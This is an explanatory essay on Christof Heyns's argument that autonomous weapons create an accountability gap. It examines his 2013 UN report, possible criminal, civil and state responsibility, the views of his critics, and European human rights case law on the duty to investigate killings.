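# Christof Heyns on the accountability gap created by autonomous weapons

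## Christof Heyns and the law on who answers for a killing

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. If it kills a civilian unlawfully, it cannot stand trial as a soldier might, and perhaps no court could properly convict or fine the people who wrote its software, built it or sent it out. Lawyers call this an accountability gap. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, put the problem before the United Nations in 2013 as one of several reasons to halt work on autonomous weapons. He later argued that the gap is itself a breach of the right to life.

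### Heyns, his office and the 2013 report

Heyns (1959–2021) taught human rights law at the University of Pretoria. His colleagues Bradlow and Viljoen (2021) recount in *Christof Heyns (1959–2021)* that he helped found the university's Centre for Human Rights under apartheid. He was later dean of the law faculty. From 2010 to 2016 he was the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, the UN's expert on unlawful killings. He then sat until 2020 on the Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights.

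A special rapporteur is an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council, a UN body made up of states. These experts are not UN staff and draw no salary, according to the UN's human rights office, OHCHR (2025). The post Heyns held dates from 1982. The UN Human Rights Council's resolution *Mandate of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2011) set the terms under which he worked in 2013. It requires the rapporteur to examine such killings "in all circumstances and for whatever reason", to report every year with recommendations, and to respond when an execution is imminent.

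The office has little power beyond that. The same resolution only "urges" states to cooperate, and invites them to give the recommendations "due consideration". A United Nations fact sheet of 2001 explains that a rapporteur cannot enter a country on official business without its government's approval. Heyns's predecessor, the Australian lawyer Philip Alston, complained in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2007) that uncooperative states had kept him out of 90 per cent of the countries he had asked to visit. So nothing that Heyns wrote about weapons bound any state, and he had to persuade states to accept his reading of the law.

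Alston had also raised the subject of robots before Heyns. In *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Alston (2010) asked who would be responsible if a robot killed civilians in violation of international law, and listed the programmer, the officials who approved the program, the commander and the soldier who could have supervised but chose not to as possibilities. He also asked whether it might sometimes be right to hold no individual responsible for plainly unlawful deaths. He left the questions open and recommended that the Secretary-General convene a group of experts. Heyns came to the subject through drones, having taken office while the United States was rapidly expanding its drone strikes. In the memorial essay *Science, technology, and human rights*, Aronson recalls Heyns's greatest worry, which was that artificial intelligence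 might next take weapons out of meaningful human control.

Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, dated 9 April 2013, discusses legal responsibility in seven of its 126 paragraphs. Elsewhere Heyns asked whether autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war, whether they would make it easier for governments to start wars, and whether a machine should ever decide to kill a person. He acknowledged that robots would not act out of revenge, panic or fear, and that a robot that recorded its own actions might improve accountability. But he wanted states to deliberate before the technology arrived. He asked every state to declare a national moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of these weapons until there was an international framework for them. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch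 was already campaigning for an outright ban instead. Heyns also proposed a high-level panel that would publish its findings within a year.

The Human Rights Council debated the report on 30 May 2013. According to *Consensus* (2013), by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wanted a ban, this was the first time that nations had discussed what to do about such weapons. Much of the argument was about whether the Council was the right place for the discussion. UN Geneva's (2013) summary of the session records that the European Union, France, the United States and the United Kingdom all thought other bodies were better suited to it. Heyns answered that the disarmament and human rights communities should both take part. Pakistan called for a prohibition, and Sierra Leone said that robots raised questions about accountability. The United Kingdom said that existing international law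 was sufficient and that it would not support a ban. According to the Campaign, it was also the only state to oppose a moratorium.

Britain's position that existing law is sufficient directly contradicts Heyns's worry. If Britain is right, it should be possible to say who is responsible under that law when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully. Article 36's *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots* (2013) objected that Britain had held no public or parliamentary debate that could support such confidence. It also noted that the British government had promised to keep its weapons always under human control. A state that keeps that promise may never face the problem, but its protection would come from the promise rather than from existing law.

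### In, on and out of the loop

Heyns called the weapons "lethal autonomous robotics", or LARs. Following common usage, he defined them as robotic weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch both endorsed this wording. For Heyns, the important element was the robot's "choice" of target and of whether to use lethal force. He put "choice" in quotation marks and added that autonomy in a robot is nothing like free will or moral agency.

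Military writers describe the human role in terms of a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. An armed drone has a human "in the loop" because an operator, perhaps thousands of miles away, picks the target and decides to fire. With an autonomous weapon, the human is "out of the loop". Supervised autonomy falls between the two, with a human "on the loop" who watches the machine and can override it.

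Even when a weapon has nobody in the loop, humans remain in what Heyns called a "wider loop". They program the weapon's ultimate goals, decide to activate it and, if necessary, switch it off. A commander might send a weapon to destroy armed vehicles in a certain valley over the next six hours. That is a grave decision, but she has not decided to kill the driver of any particular truck. Responsibility for a driver's death is hard to assign because many people were involved but none of them chose to kill that driver.

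Heyns doubted that human supervision would always close the accountability gap, because a supervisor may be unable to stop an attack. A robot may make decisions in nanoseconds, and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind them. In such a case, he argued, humans are in fact out of the loop and the weapon counts as autonomous, whatever its designers call it. Alston had cited research which found that human operators' performance fell by half, on average, when they controlled even two unmanned aircraft at a time. Because those operators were flying the aircraft remotely, the finding is only indirect evidence about people who oversee autonomous ones, but it makes it hard to treat an override button as proof of control. Heyns did not say how much time or information a supervisor would need to have real control.

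He also distinguished autonomous machines from automatic ones. An automatic machine, such as a household appliance, works in a structured and predictable setting. An autonomous machine can work in an open setting, where conditions are unstructured and changing. Its behaviour may therefore be unpredictable, especially in the chaos of a battle or when it meets other autonomous systems. For a lawyer, this unpredictability is the more important part of the distinction, because much of the law of blame depends on what a person could have foreseen.

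It is less clear how existing weapons fit these categories. In 2013 Heyns wrote that no state had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy. Yet his list of systems then in use included the Israeli Harpy, which he described as a "fire-and-forget" autonomous weapon system that finds, attacks and destroys radar emitters. Three years earlier, Alston had classed the Harpy as a weapon with a human in the loop. The United States told the Council that the issue was not new, since certain missiles with an autonomous mode had been in service for decades. Taken literally, Heyns's definition seems to cover the Harpy. He may have been thinking of machines that would pick out human beings in surroundings far more varied than an air-defence site, since most of his report is about such cases.

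### When a killing is arbitrary

An accountability gap can arise only where a killing was unlawful, because nobody needs to stand trial for a lawful one. Two bodies of international law determine whether a killing was lawful. Both prohibit the "arbitrary" deprivation of life, but they set very different tests for what counts as arbitrary.

International human rights law covers what states owe to individuals, in peace and in war. Governments may suspend some rights in an emergency, but not the right to life. Outside armed conflict, police and soldiers may kill only when necessary to protect life, and they must use less-than-lethal means first where they can. Alston applied these rules to remote killing in a 2010 study, which Heyns and his co-editors later reprinted in the chapter *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Alston concluded that a targeted drone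 killing outside armed conflict is almost never likely to be legal, and that the death of anyone other than the target, such as a relative nearby, would be an arbitrary deprivation of life. Heyns thought these standards would be especially hard to meet with autonomous weapons, and he feared governments would use such weapons at home anyway, for instance against demonstrators.

International humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, and it permits some killings, including some of bystanders, that would be violations in peacetime. A soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who poses no immediate threat, unless the enemy is surrendering or out of action through wounds. Under the rule of distinction, civilians may be targeted only if they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target may kill civilians nearby if the harm the commander expects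 is not excessive compared with the military advantage she anticipates. A killing in war is arbitrary if it breaks rules such as these.

Heyns thought some autonomous weapons might pass these tests, such as one that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield. He contrasted this with a weapon that had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. If the weapon cannot reliably make that distinction, he wrote, using it in that situation is unlawful.

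Heyns also reported the philosopher Peter Asaro's broader view that humanitarian law implicitly requires a human to make the decision to kill. On that view, every killing by an autonomous weapon is arbitrary, even that of an enemy soldier in battle. The accountability argument does not depend on this view, because it requires only that some killings be unlawful under the ordinary rules.

### Criminal, civil and state responsibility

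If the weapon unlawfully shoots and kills the man carrying the piece of metal, his family might seek justice in three ways.

In a criminal trial, a prosecutor must prove, to a high standard, both what a particular person did and that they had the state of mind the crime requires, which for war crimes is usually intent or knowledge. Conviction brings punishment, usually prison. Under command responsibility, a superior who ordered nothing can also be guilty if she knew or should have known of her subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Alston observed that individual and command responsibility are generally easy to determine with a remotely controlled weapon, because a human being made the final decision to use lethal force. Without that decision, the prosecutor has to look for the required state of mind among people further removed from the killing, who may not have meant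 to harm anyone.

The family could instead sue. A civil defendant may be a company as well as a person, and the usual remedy is money. The claimant normally has to prove fault, such as careless design, but only to the lower standard of more likely than not. Under strict liability she need not prove fault. Many countries already make manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, however careful the manufacturers were. Heyns noted a proposal to treat the makers and programmers of autonomous weapons in a similar way. A civil judgment compensates the family without finding that anybody committed a crime, and it depends on relatives, who may be poor and live in another country, to bring the case.

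The last possibility is to hold the state itself responsible. The family, or another state on its behalf, must show that the killing is attributable to the state and that it violated the state's international obligations. Acts that a country's armed forces carry out in its service count as the state's own, so there is generally no need to identify a guilty soldier. A responsible state cannot be imprisoned, but it must stop the violation and make reparation, often by paying compensation. Under the UN Human Rights Council's resolution, states must also investigate every suspected unlawful execution, identify those responsible and bring them to justice, and compensate the victims or their families.

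Much of the later dispute is about how far this state liability can make up for the absence of a guilty person. Heyns called individual and state responsibility together "fundamental" to accountability, and he suggested that the law might have to rely more on state responsibility when weapons are autonomous. He made an exception for weapons used by non-state groups. If rebels or a drug cartel deploy an autonomous weapon, there may be no state to hold responsible, and the victim's family is left with the criminal and civil courts.

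## Why each possible culprit might escape responsibility

Suppose an army is fighting insurgents who wear plain clothes and live among the people of a town. A colonel orders an autonomous weapon into one district, and a sergeant activates it. A man there is carrying home a large piece of metal to mend his roof. The weapon classifies him as a fighter with a rocket launcher and kills him. The example is Heyns's own, with a colonel and a sergeant added so that we can ask whether each person he named would answer for the death.

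### Heyns's argument step by step

Heyns wanted someone to answer for such deaths because he thought that, without the promise of accountability, there would be less to deter people from causing them. He then argued as follows:

1. Robots have no moral agency, so nobody can hold a robot responsible for a killing in any recognisable way.
2. Many people share in making and deploying an autonomous weapon. They include programmers, the people who build or sell the hardware, commanders, the subordinates who deploy it and political leaders.
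3. Each of these people may prove inappropriate or impractical to hold responsible.
4. If all of them do, there is a "responsibility vacuum", and every use of the weapons goes unpunished.
5. If the nature of a weapon makes responsibility for its consequences impossible, its use is unethical and unlawful.

Hardly anyone disputes that a robot cannot be held accountable for breaking the laws of war. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2022) calls it undisputed that humans must retain responsibility for that reason.

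The rest of the argument is conditional. Heyns wrote of a "potential" gap and said that responsibility "could be an overriding issue", but he did not claim to have ruled out every candidate for responsibility. In the report's summary, he wrote that deploying the weapons may be unacceptable because "no adequate system of legal accountability can be devised", which could suggest that he thought the problem insoluble. The body of the report is a better guide to his view, because straight after the argument he listed several possible solutions, such as assigning responsibility in advance, and he would have had little reason to do so if he had ruled them all out.

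Even as a conditional, the argument goes too far in two places. First, a company may be an impractical defendant because the dead man's family cannot afford a lawyer. That is a serious injustice, but it does not make responsibility impossible, as the last step requires. Second, a responsibility vacuum in some cases would not mean impunity in all of them. If the colonel had sent the weapon out to kill civilians, a court could convict her just as if she had used a rifle.

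### Sparrow's "Killer Robots"

For the last step Heyns cited a chapter by Gianmarco Veruggio and Keith Abney on the ethics of robotics, and an article by the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow. Heyns's wording is close to that of Sparrow (2007), who wrote in *Killer Robots* that it is unethical to use a weapon whose nature makes it "typically impossible" to hold individuals responsible for the casualties it causes. Sparrow argued that killing an enemy when nobody takes responsibility for the decision treats the enemy like vermin, and that grieving relatives have a right to know who was responsible and why. He accepted that accidents in war sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objected to weapons that typically have this result.

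Sparrow imagined an aircraft with a sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He argued that the programmers are not to blame if they warned the army of the risk, or if the machine has learned to act in ways they could neither predict nor control, just as parents are not responsible for children who have left their care. He thought it was also unfair to blame the commander if the machine really chooses its own targets, and that punishing the machine would be meaningless unless it could suffer. Sparrow compared such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them but are too immature to be held responsible for what they do.

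This reasoning fits Heyns's robots badly, because Sparrow had in mind machines with something like beliefs, desires and values of their own, whereas Heyns ruled out any moral agency in his robots. Sparrow accepted that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, the comparison with artillery "may be close enough", although he found this an odd way to treat supposedly smart weapons. An officer who orders artillery fire takes the risk that a shell will land off target. By the same reasoning, the colonel may well be responsible for the man's death, at least morally.

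Heyns also went further than Sparrow, who concluded only that using the weapons would be unethical, by adding that it would be "unlawful". The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof rejects that step. In *War Torts* (2016), she maintains that a weapon's legality has never depended on whether an individual can be held responsible for the violations that follow from its use. The tests that the law-of-war scholar Michael Schmitt (2013) applied to autonomous weapons concern their effects, such as whether they cause needless suffering and whether soldiers can direct them at military targets. Both works Heyns cited for the claim of unlawfulness are about ethics, so he still needed a legal argument.

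### The colonel and the sergeant

Heyns considered whether the colonel might be guilty under the doctrine of command responsibility. According to Crootof, a prosecutor must prove that a commander had effective control over a subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the subordinate's crime, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

Nearly all of this is hard to prove against the colonel. The weapon has no intentions, so it has committed no crime for her to prevent. She cannot punish it, and if it fires faster than she can react, she cannot stop it. Judges at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal also required that a commander have information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". Knowing that complicated machines sometimes fail probably doesn't meet that standard, since every commander also knows that human soldiers sometimes commit crimes. Heyns himself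 doubted whether commanders could understand a robot's programming well enough to deserve criminal liability.

But command responsibility may be the wrong charge, because the colonel gave the order herself. Schmitt made this case in a reply to Human Rights Watch two months before Heyns's report appeared. He argued that a person commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack by using a weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters in a place where the two mix, and that a commander who orders the attack commits the same crime. According to Crootof's summary of *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), the Geneva law professor Marco Sassòli also thought that a commander's responsibility for such a weapon was closer to direct responsibility than to command responsibility. Heyns did not discuss this possibility, which is the largest omission in his treatment of commanders.

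Whether Schmitt's charge fits depends on what the colonel knew. If test reports had told her that the weapon often mistakes tools for guns, it fits. Ignorance of the programming would be no excuse, because she can understand a test result without understanding the code. If the weapon had passed realistic tests, the charge probably fails. Crootof agrees with Schmitt about the reckless commander. Crootof's "hard case" is a killing in which nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, since international law generally treats a killing as a war crime only if somebody did. The default rule of the International Criminal Court appears stricter, since it requires that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events.

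Heyns listed subordinates who deploy a weapon, such as the sergeant, as candidates for responsibility but gave no reason why it would be wrong to hold them responsible. Schmitt's charge would apply to her too if she knew about the defect, but more probably she trusted the colonel and the tests. Her position changes if she was watching through the weapon's camera. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023) introduces work by the legal researcher Marta Bo on whether it is a crime not to stop an autonomous weapon that is launching an unlawful attack. A court could fairly judge the sergeant's failure to act if she could see that the man was carrying roofing and had ten seconds to intervene, but not if she had only a tenth of a second.

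### The programmer and the manufacturer

Schmitt held that someone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is accountable for them. That is plainly right, but he himself hoped such programming was improbable. Sassòli argued more broadly that a human is always involved, if only in producing and programming the weapon, and that it is more reasonable to expect compliance with the law from a person in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier on the battlefield.

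A programmer has more time than a soldier to think about men with pieces of metal, but Sassòli's point about who is likely to obey the law does not settle who is guilty when the weapon kills the wrong person anyway. If the team trained the weapon on many pictures of armed fighters and few of workmen with tools, nobody noticed, and the weapon then killed a workman, the team helped to cause his death. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), causing a death is not enough, because legal responsibility also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, which is especially hard to prove when a machine's behaviour is unpredictable. Sassòli himself wrote that the accountability of those who produce and program the weapons "must be clarified".

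A victim's family might do better in a civil court, where they need not prove a guilty state of mind. But Heyns worried that victims abroad could not afford to sue. He was also concerned that product liability law was largely untested on robots, and that so many people build an autonomous weapon that no single person is likely to understand how all its parts interact.

The complexity of the weapon matters less than Heyns suggested. Under strict liability, the family would not have to find out which engineer made the mistake, and the engineers' ignorance would not protect the company. The family would normally still have to show that the product was defective. That could be difficult if the company had told the army that the weapon would pick the wrong target in one attack in a thousand, and it erred at that rate. The cost of suing from abroad is a better reason to doubt that the family could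 hold the company liable, although it makes the claim impractical rather than impossible, and legal aid could reduce the cost.

### Political leaders

Heyns gave no reason why political leaders would escape responsibility either. In one way they are better placed than the colonel to foresee the man's death. If the weapon picks the wrong target in one attack in a thousand, the colonel has no particular reason to expect her attack to go wrong, but a defence minister who approves the weapon for ten thousand attacks should expect about ten such deaths.

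The American law professor Geoffrey Corn would hold the officials who procure a weapon responsible for its foreseeable failures. Crootof objects that this would punish negligence as a war crime. Fatal accidents are common in war, and if carelessness were enough, she argues, every commander would be a war criminal. Her objection is weaker if a minister had read the weapon's error rate, because he then knowingly accepted the risk. Still, any minister who buys artillery knows that some shells will kill the wrong people, so that knowledge alone can hardly make him a criminal.

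Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, since a minister who volunteered would have agreed to take the blame. His agreement would not support a criminal conviction, because a court would still need proof that he had committed a crime himself. He might have to resign, or pay compensation if he had promised to.

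### Whether there is a gap at all

Everything so far assumes that the killing was unlawful, which is harder to show the more careful everyone was. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the rule of distinction, which it says forbids combatants to make civilians the object of attack or to attack indiscriminately. On that reading, an army that tested its weapon properly and sent it after fighters may have broken no rule when it killed the man by mistake, in which case there is no accountability gap.

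The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller objects that human soldiers make such mistakes too. If a frightened soldier had honestly taken the metal for a rocket launcher and fired, he would not have committed a war crime. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025), a reply to Heller, reports his view that the lack of accountability is no different when an autonomous weapon makes the mistake. Heller's rejoinder, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), takes up the comparison of humans with machines among other points still in dispute.

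These objections only narrow the gap. Humanitarian law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. Schmitt gives the example of using a surveillance drone to locate the enemy more precisely before launching an autonomous weapon. If the colonel could easily have done this but carelessly did not, she broke the law. But carelessness is usually not enough for a war crime, so the death may be unlawful even though nobody is guilty of an international crime.

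Heller is right that the same thing can happen with a rifle. The gap is therefore a special reason to worry about autonomous weapons only if they make such deaths more common or harder to investigate. In his paragraphs on responsibility, Heyns offered no evidence on how often such deaths would occur. A careless colonel may also still face some punishment. Crootof notes that, under the Red Cross's commentary on the laws of war, someone who culpably fails to seek precise information should face at least disciplinary sanctions. American military law makes some negligent killings a crime, and Azerbaijan and the Netherlands recognize war crimes committed through negligence.

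### The state

Heyns did not list the state among the candidates whom it might be inappropriate or impractical to hold responsible, which weakens his argument considerably. If the state can be held responsible for the man's death, responsibility is not impossible, and the last step of the argument does not apply. He might reply that accountability needs both individual and state responsibility, but then he would have to explain why state responsibility alone is not enough.

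Attributing the killing to the state looks fairly easy. Crootof argues that a state is responsible for the autonomous weapons it fields, whether they are compared to soldiers or to guns. The colonel and the sergeant were also acting in the state's service. Gaeta, in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, examines whether the law can treat what such a weapon does as the weapon's own "act". That is a difficulty for anyone who treats the weapon as an agent, but the decision to send it into the district was a human act on any view.

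Proving a violation may be harder. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2025) recalls that in 2019 the parties to the UN's convention on conventional weapons reaffirmed that humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. But if the army took every feasible precaution, there may have been no breach, and the state may owe the family nothing. Crootof proposes making states strictly liable for what their autonomous weapons do, so that a state would have to pay however careful it had been. She argues that the weapons remain dangerous even when used carefully, and that a state that had to pay for every accident would think harder about how often to use them.

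Even a state that is clearly responsible may never be taken to court. Only states can sue at the International Court of Justice, and the state being sued must have consented to its jurisdiction. When Crootof wrote, 72 of the UN's 193 members had accepted it in advance, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. The man's own government may have political reasons not to sue. His family could sue in a national court, but foreign states generally have immunity there.

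The closest real case Crootof describes ended without a ruling. In July 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard, 66 of them children. The ship's Aegis combat system could operate autonomously but was in a semi-autonomous mode. By Crootof's account, it mislabelled the airliner as a fighter jet, and the crew authorised it to fire despite data suggesting the plane was no threat. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice. The United States contested the court's jurisdiction and in 1996 agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. It never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone.

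Because humans approved that attack, the case cannot show how a court would treat a weapon that had chosen its own target. But it gives reason not to expect too much from state responsibility, since everyone knew which state had fired and no court ever held it responsible. The United States offered compensation shortly after the attack, while rejecting Iran's talk of a "massacre". Crootof suspects that states are more willing to pay for such deaths than to accept moral blame for them.

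## Why a killing without accountability breaches the right to life

Four years after his UN report, Heyns supplied the legal argument it lacked. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he wrote that the right to life prohibits taking life arbitrarily and requires accountability when someone does. A state that fails to ensure accountability violates the right to life, in addition to any wrong it did in the killing itself.

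Suppose the shooting of the man carrying roofing broke the laws of war. His death was then arbitrary, and the state violated his right to life. If nobody can be held accountable for his death, Heyns would say the state has violated that right a second time. On this view, the state owes the victim accountability even if holding someone accountable deters no one.

Heyns already held this view of the right in 2014, when he called prevention and accountability the two "dimensions" of the right to life in a report to the UN General Assembly, although he was discussing regional human rights systems, not weapons. Even in 2017 he gave the accountability gap only about two pages, and he relied on two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights for the components of prevention and accountability.

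### What the European court decided

The older case, *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), arose after British soldiers shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army whom they suspected of being on a bombing mission. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned that a ban on arbitrary killing would be ineffective in practice without a procedure for reviewing whether the state had used force lawfully. The right to life therefore requires "some form of effective official investigation" when state agents kill. Britain had met that duty through a public inquest that sat for nineteen days and heard 79 witnesses, and at which the families' lawyers cross-examined soldiers and police officers. The court still found that Britain had violated the right to life, because of how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation.

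In *Kaya v. Turkey* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to investigate a death properly, even though the court did not find it proved that the security forces had killed the man unlawfully. Abdülmenaf Kaya died of gunshot wounds in south-east Turkey in March 1993. His brother said that the security forces had murdered him, while the government said that he was a terrorist who had died in a gun battle. The prosecutor simply believed the soldiers. He took no statements from them at the scene, and nobody tested Kaya's hands for gunpowder or checked the gun for fingerprints. The authorities then handed the body to villagers, which made further tests impossible.

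*Kaya* supports the core of Heyns's claim because it shows that a state can violate the right to life by what it fails to do after a death. It also goes beyond his wording, since Heyns asked for accountability after an arbitrary killing, but Turkey had to investigate a killing that might have been lawful. In the *Case of Yasa v. Turkey* (1998), the court added that the duty to investigate applies even where nobody has shown that state agents were involved. An army could not avoid an investigation by announcing that its weapon had made an understandable mistake. It could not use the pressures of war as an excuse either, because the court held in *Kaya* that frequent armed clashes do not remove the duty.

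### The wider law on investigating deaths

These judgments interpret a European treaty, which does not bind the United States, China or most other countries likely to build autonomous weapons. Heyns's 2014 survey shows that other regional bodies set similar requirements. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights requires independent investigations, followed by prosecutions based on their findings. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights expects states to have institutions that can investigate, punish and redress killings.

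The UN also has a 1991 manual on investigating suspicious deaths, the Minnesota Protocol. Heyns led a revision that appeared in 2016. Aronson, who contributed to it, explains that the revised text sets out when a state must investigate a potentially unlawful death and what it must then do, from managing the scene to identifying the remains. He adds that a failure to investigate itself violates the right to life. But the protocol is guidance for investigators, not a treaty, and it isn't entirely independent support for Heyns's view, since he oversaw the revision.

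The Human Rights Committee, which Heyns had joined by then, made the most direct statement about autonomous weapons in *General comment No. 36* (2018), its interpretation of the right to life. In the paragraph on weapons, which Shany (2024) quotes in *To Use AI or Not to Use AI*, the committee wrote that developing autonomous weapons "raises difficult legal and ethical questions concerning the right to life", including questions about legal responsibility. It concluded that states should not develop such weapons and put them into operation unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life.

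That puts the burden of proof on the states that want the weapons, as Heyns had done in 2013. But the committee did not go as far as he did. It treated responsibility as a difficult question and did not declare that a gap exists or that one would violate the right to life. Shany, the committee's rapporteur for the comment, reads the paragraph as a moratorium rather than a ban. He thinks the weapons could be compatible with the right to life once there is enough evidence that they comply with the law and there are adequate safeguards for supervision and accountability.

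### From an investigation to a culprit

All these authorities require a state to investigate. Requiring somebody to be answerable for the death goes further. Suppose the army investigates the man's death properly. Engineers replay the weapon's recordings, and the family's lawyer questions the colonel and the sergeant. The inquiry finds that the weapon misidentified roofing as a rocket launcher, that realistic tests had not revealed the flaw, and that nobody had been careless.

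Such an inquiry would probably satisfy the test in *Kaya*, where the court said that the procedural side of the right to life secures the accountability of state agents through "independent and public scrutiny" capable of determining whether the force was justified. The inquiry has determined that it was not, and did not need to find a culprit to do so. In *McCann*, too, the court was satisfied with the inquest although no soldier went to prison. In his 2013 United Nations report, Heyns suggested that states might have to fit the weapons with recording devices and review the footage of every lethal use, whoever had died. This would make such scrutiny easier.

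The judges in *Kaya* did ask for more under a separate right, the right to an effective remedy, on which Human Rights Watch also relies. Where relatives have an arguable case that state agents killed unlawfully, that right requires an investigation "capable of leading to the identification and punishment of those responsible", as well as compensation where appropriate. If nobody could be responsible for a machine's decision, no investigation could meet this standard. But the judges were criticising a prosecutor who had not looked for culprits, and they did not consider a case in which a diligent prosecutor finds that there are none. They also said that the duty to provide a remedy is broader than the duty under the right to life, which Heyns invoked.

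Heyns thought accountability for a killing must be "possible in principle", so that people continue to recognise the rules. He accepted that it often fails in practice, and he did not claim that every wrongful death must have a culprit. An honest inquiry that clears a soldier who shot someone could have found him guilty if the evidence had shown that he fired out of malice. Heyns was worried about weapons for which no inquiry could find anyone guilty, whatever it uncovered.

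This standard is more reasonable than requiring a culprit for every death, and it fits the reasoning in *McCann*. If a ban on killing is ineffective without a procedure for review, it may be almost as ineffective when the review can never find anyone responsible. But neither judgment contains this step, so a state could reject Heyns's extension without contradicting either. The standard is also fairly easy to meet, because accountability is possible in principle if a court could convict a colonel who knew of the weapon's flaw, even if the actual inquiry clears her.

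Heyns's formula requires accountability where an arbitrary killing has occurred. Aronson goes further, writing that deploying systems that cannot themselves be accountable risks violating the right to life "at least in theory", even if nobody ever dies. His wording is too broad, because a rifle cannot be accountable either, and what matters is whether a human being can answer for its use.

A narrower version of Aronson's claim is more plausible. The European treaty says that the law shall protect everyone's right to life, and a government that fielded a weapon knowing that no one could be held legally accountable for misusing it might breach that duty before anyone died. There is some precedent for finding a violation without a death. Heyns's 2014 report describes a case in which the African Commission held that death threats against a Nigerian man had violated his right to life. But that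 man was an identifiable victim. When an army has only deployed a weapon, it is hard to say whose right it has violated, and it seems more accurate to say that the state has failed to take precautions.

### Control and blame

Heyns argued that autonomous weapons make accountability impossible because we hold people responsible for what they control. Without meaningful human control, he said, it is hard to see how anyone can be responsible. Where someone does have such control, even "at the outer edges of the decision-making loop", investigators can identify that person and assign blame according to the degree of control.

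The British group Article 36 had proposed meaningful human control as a standard for judging autonomous weapons. In 2015 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted the standard in its *General Comment No.3* on the right to life. Heyns did not think the standard required a human to approve every shot. He wrote that it might be enough for humans to program the weapon and be able to override it, if they had time. He imagined a commander hiding in a building with several civilians. The army could flatten the building or send in a weapon programmed to find and attack only him. Heyns thought the second option might well keep the attack under meaningful human control, because a person had chosen the target, the space was confined and the weapon would strike soon after its release.

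The colonel has less control than that. She chose the district and the mission, but the weapon selected the man. Heyns did not say whether her control would be enough, and his definition does not settle it. He called meaningful human control the "flipside of the coin of accountability" and asked whether there is enough control "to allow for effective accountability". If meaningful control just means enough control for accountability, then by definition nobody can be accountable without it, and we would have to decide whether the colonel is accountable before we could say whether she had meaningful control. The argument needs a test of control that does not depend on accountability. Heyns came nearest to one with the features of the building example (the choice of target, the limits on time and place, a usable override).

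People are probably also responsible for some things they do not control at the time. A commander can be responsible for releasing a weapon that she knows she cannot control, just as she can be for firing artillery. Heyns might count her decision to release it as control at the outer edge of the loop. But then very few weapons would be beyond human control, and the accountability gap would cover only cases where nobody could have foreseen the danger.

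Heyns saw a different danger where many people each have a little control. "If everyone is responsible, in effect no one is," he warned. In 2013 he had listed "splitting" responsibility among those who might bear it as a possible solution, so he seems to have become more sceptical of it. His warning is sound about human behaviour, since a programmer, a tester and a colonel may each assume that another has checked how the weapon treats men with tools. It is less persuasive about law, because a legislature can make one defendant liable for all the damage and let that defendant recover a share from the others. The family would then get its money, but this would not justify a prison sentence for someone whose part was small.

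### Forty errors or ten

The strongest reason to accept a loss of accountability would be that autonomous weapons saved lives. Heyns addressed this argument in a 2020 lecture, published after his death as *Assessing the Intersection Between Technology and Human Rights*. He asked his audience to suppose that humans make mistakes 40 per cent of the time and computers make targeting mistakes 10 per cent of the time, and then asked what we should do about the 10 per cent. The figures are plainly hypothetical.

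Suppose that in 100 strikes, human soldiers would unlawfully kill 40 civilians by mistake and autonomous weapons would kill 10. Someone could potentially be held accountable for each of the 40 deaths, but perhaps nobody could be for the 10. If a government rejected the weapons for this reason, it would preserve the possibility of accountability, but 30 more civilians would die.

The exchange looks even worse if soldiers rarely answer for their mistakes. If somebody answered for one in four of the 40 deaths that soldiers caused, 30 would still go unanswered, three times as many as with the machines. Soldiers would leave fewer unanswered deaths only if somebody answered for more than 30 of the 40. Heyns himself gave reasons to doubt this would happen. He called human compliance with the laws of war "appallingly low" and observed that the people who judge soldiers are mostly other soldiers,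 who are bound to sympathise. He therefore cannot defend his position as a way of reducing the number of deaths for which nobody answers.

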